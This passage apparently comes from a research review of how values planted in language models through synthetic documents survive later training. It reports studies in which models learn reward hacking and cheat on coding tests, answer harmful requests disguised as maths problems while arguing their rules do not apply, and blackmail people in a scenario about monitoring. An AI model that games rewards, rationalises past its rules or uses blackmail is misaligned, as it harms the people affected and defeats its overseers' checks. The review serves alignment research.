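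On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models still ranked in the expected order. In more varied conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model without documents. On tasks with tools, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. A tester who used only the multiple-choice questions would therefore have thought the planted difference was still there. The documents were fictional scenarios about other AI systems, and they might have had more effect if they had described the model itself.

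### A few contrary examples

Unrelated data weakens a planted value more slowly than data that contradicts it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* measures this with an invented job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then used ordinary instruction data to train it as an assistant, and finally gave it 8,192 demonstrations in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

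When following the charter conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter in 90% of cases. A copy trained on documents about cost-cutting dispatchers chose the cheapest crew in 92%. The documents determined how each model interpreted the same ambiguous demonstrations, which is the effect Li and colleagues were looking for.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with examples of the opposite motive. The charter model followed the charter in only 13% of cases, and the cost-cutting model picked the cheapest crew in 46%. Yet the altered charter model still had knowledge of the charter, and in conversation it endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

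The altered model also became more sensitive to price after training on the contrary examples. Before, it followed the charter at about the same rate however much more the charter's crew cost. Afterwards, it followed the charter much less often as the extra cost rose. A tester could easily miss a similar change in the animal-welfare copy, because the copy might still pay 2% more for free-range eggs but refuse to pay 10% more. The tester would have to repeat the price test after every stage of training.

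Replacing supervised demonstrations with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect, even though the new training didn't contradict the charter. In a smaller Gemma model, the charter documents gave a 34-point lead over a control after supervised training, but only an 8-point lead after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task. When allowed to reason first, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew.

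These results come mostly from single training runs in an invented world, where profit may have been the more familiar motive. The same researchers found a less abrupt decline when they repeated Li and colleagues' work on preventing harmful actions by AI agents. Qwen2.5-32B took such actions in 67% of test cases. Demonstrations of good behaviour lowered this to 44%, and documents followed by demonstrations lowered it to 6%. When 2% of the demonstrations showed the opposite behaviour, the rate rose to 65% without the documents but only 31% with them. At 20%, the documents no longer helped, and the rate returned to 67%. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate only when 80% of the demonstrations were contrary.

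### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

The staged models described so far were trained on documents and a round of examples. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used a fuller training process on gpt-oss-20b. They wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. They trained the model on synthetic documents about the rules, then distilled answers from a teacher model with the constitution in its prompt. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded answers for following the constitution.

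After the training, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and the American companies, which the original model rarely did. Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for breaking a rule. In one experiment, they rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

After 60 steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, while the constitution-trained models did so for 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution on other prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%. The rule against harm may not have caused the delay, because a model trained without it was slowed by about as much.

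The constitution did change how the models reasoned. The constitution-trained models gave 92% of their harmful answers after arguing that their rules didn't apply, for example because a prison knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. An auditor who looked for mentions of the rules would find many, even though the rules no longer prevented the behaviour.

In the second experiment, the models earned reward by passing coding tasks, which they could do by cheating. The constitution-trained models learned to cheat on held-out coding tasks too. But on short writing tasks with flawed scoring rules, they cheated about half as often as the original model given the same training. The planted value had partly survived outside the kind of task where training rewarded breaking it.

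The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived later training, but the preference for America often faded, even when that training did not reward breaking the rules. It is unclear why they differed. The cheese rule names twelve particular products, while favouring America has to affect many kinds of choices, so the broader preference may be easier to disturb. If so, test models with broad values would be more likely to lose them in later training, but two preferences in one 20-billion-parameter model are too few to establish this.

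The study also weakens the case for explaining a value's reasons in the training data. Li and colleagues found that explanations made models less likely to reinterpret their rules. Khursheed and colleagues trained models on three constitutions. The first gave no reasons for its rules, the second justified them by the constitution's own authority, and the third derived four of its rules from American interests. The resulting models held up about equally well. But each constitution had only one training run, and American interests may not be a very persuasive reason to avoid harm.

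Planted traits are sometimes harder to remove. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. The improvements extended beyond the subjects covered in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. According to Khursheed and colleagues, these models also resisted harmful fine-tuning better than models given the same amount of other training. Reinforcement learning across many situations may therefore make a value more durable than training on documents can.

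### Approval that didn't change the lesson

A planted belief can pass every direct test and still not affect what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny tested this with *reward hacking*, or earning reward through flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learn to reward hack during reinforcement learning can develop emergent misalignment. A system prompt that describes the hacking as acceptable during training can prevent this, apparently because the hacking no longer suggests bad intentions. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could plant the idea that hacking is acceptable before reinforcement learning.

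They wrote roughly 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. That is about ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used to plant a fact. After training on these documents, Llama 3.3 70B spoke well of reward hacking, used the idea in related tasks and defended it in debate. It also gave more favourable judgements of the answers it would later learn to produce.

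The researchers then trained the model on 103 coding problems whose incorrect tests rewarded cheating. They combined ten measures of misconduct into a score from 0 to 1. Four runs of the document-trained model scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the documents appeared to make the outcome worse. The prompt that excused hacking kept misalignment near the level of models that had never learned to hack.

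Part of the difference already existed before the reinforcement learning. The document-trained model had begun to blackmail people in one scenario about a new monitoring system. Excluding that scenario, its score rose from 0.298 to 0.432 after it learned to hack, while the ordinary model's rose from 0.265 to 0.298. Learning to hack therefore did more damage to the model that had approved of hacking beforehand.

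Documents can steer this kind of learning in other cases. The researchers trained another copy on about 19,000 documents in which AI systems that hack rewards also judge actions by their consequences. The copy's moral reasoning changed little until it learned to hack, and then it appealed to consequences much more often. The ordinary model did not change in this way when it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny attribute the different outcomes of the two document sets to the older link between cheating and bad character, which the first set had to override.

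Another explanation is that the documents and the later training were about different things. In the published sample document, the admired AI systems find loopholes and report them, but in the coding tasks the model earned its reward by using loopholes and didn't have to report anything. A model could accept the documents and still treat silent cheating as a sign of bad character. The tested model's approval of its own cheating answers is evidence against this explanation, but Jose and Stastny agree that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better. They tested one model in one training environment.

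For the animal-welfare copy, this suggests checking what it learns from later training as well as whether it defends the hens. Suppose later training rewards it for cutting a caterer's costs. The documents might lead it to treat this as a limited instruction from one client, or it might learn that costs come first in general. Its answers before that training wouldn't show which would happen.

### Adding the change after training is finished

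Running every later stage of training for each planted value is expensive. In October 2026, Nutter and colleagues proposed grafting, which adds the change to the finished assistant instead. Grafting is meant to limit damage and to approximate a model trained on the documents before it became an assistant.

The approximation leaves out one thing. Let $\Delta$ be the change from the documents and $P(\theta)$ the change that assistant training makes when it starts from weights $\theta$. Then

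$$\theta_{\text{early}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + P(\theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta), \qquad \theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + P(\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

The two models differ by $P(\theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta) - P(\theta_{\text{base}})$, which is how the planted change alters the result of assistant training. A graft therefore can't show whether a value would survive that training or influence it, but comparing a graft with a model trained in the real order shows how much effect the later training had.

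Nutter and colleagues made this comparison in Qwen3-14B, with concern for animals as the planted value. The planted behaviour scored 29 out of 100 in a control model, 46 in a model trained on the documents before assistant training, and 72 in the graft. The same change in weights raised the score by 43 points when the researchers added it after assistant training, but by only 17 when they added it before. Their assistant training used 200,000 examples, far fewer than a commercial model's would.

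They found a larger gap in a 120-billion-parameter model that Cho and colleagues had trained on documents about a constitution. The table gives the share of runs in which each version blackmailed someone in a test scenario.

| Stage | No constitution documents | Documents before assistant training | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | 19% | 0% | not applicable |
| After supervised training | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
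| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

With 400 runs per model, the 5.5-point gap between the first two columns after supervised training could be chance, but the 12.5-point gap after reinforcement learning is unlikely to be. In both rows, the graft behaved almost as if later training had not affected the planted change. Grafting is therefore a good way to plant a strong value, but it poorly predicts what would remain of that value in a real successor.

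Later training can also bring out a change that had seemed weak. The grafted Llama copies at first showed their planted behaviours much less than ordinary document-trained copies did. After training in concealment, which also included some examples of the behaviour, they came within about two points of the ordinary copies. The documents had apparently taught the grafted copies more than their first scores showed.

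### Further training as a test of depth

Slocum and colleagues test the depth of a model's beliefs at a single point in time. Training the animal-welfare copy further would test whether its value lasts and whether that value affects what the copy learns. The parent and the neutral control copy need the same extra training, because ANIMA scores rose without any new data about animals.

One version of the test would train the copy on several thousand unrelated conversations and repeat the value conflicts at intervals to show how fast the planted preference fades. Another would use purchasing examples in which the free-range eggs are also the cheapest, so that choosing them fits both concern for hens and concern for the budget. If the copy later pays extra for free-range eggs more often than before, and the control doesn't, the planted value has probably influenced how the copy interpreted the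 examples. Adding a few purchases of cheaper caged eggs would then show how easily that interpretation changes.

A builder who wants a detector's test model to resemble a successor could plant the value, continue with ordinary training, and match the value's strength to the target at the end. The value would have to start stronger than the target, because some of it will probably fade. Integrated DPO mixes the planted pairs with hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones, so the value already faces some competition from ordinary training while it is being planted. With separate stages, the builder should save a checkpoint after each one and run the detector on all of them. If detection falls much faster than the value does, the detector was probably relying on traces of the planting method.
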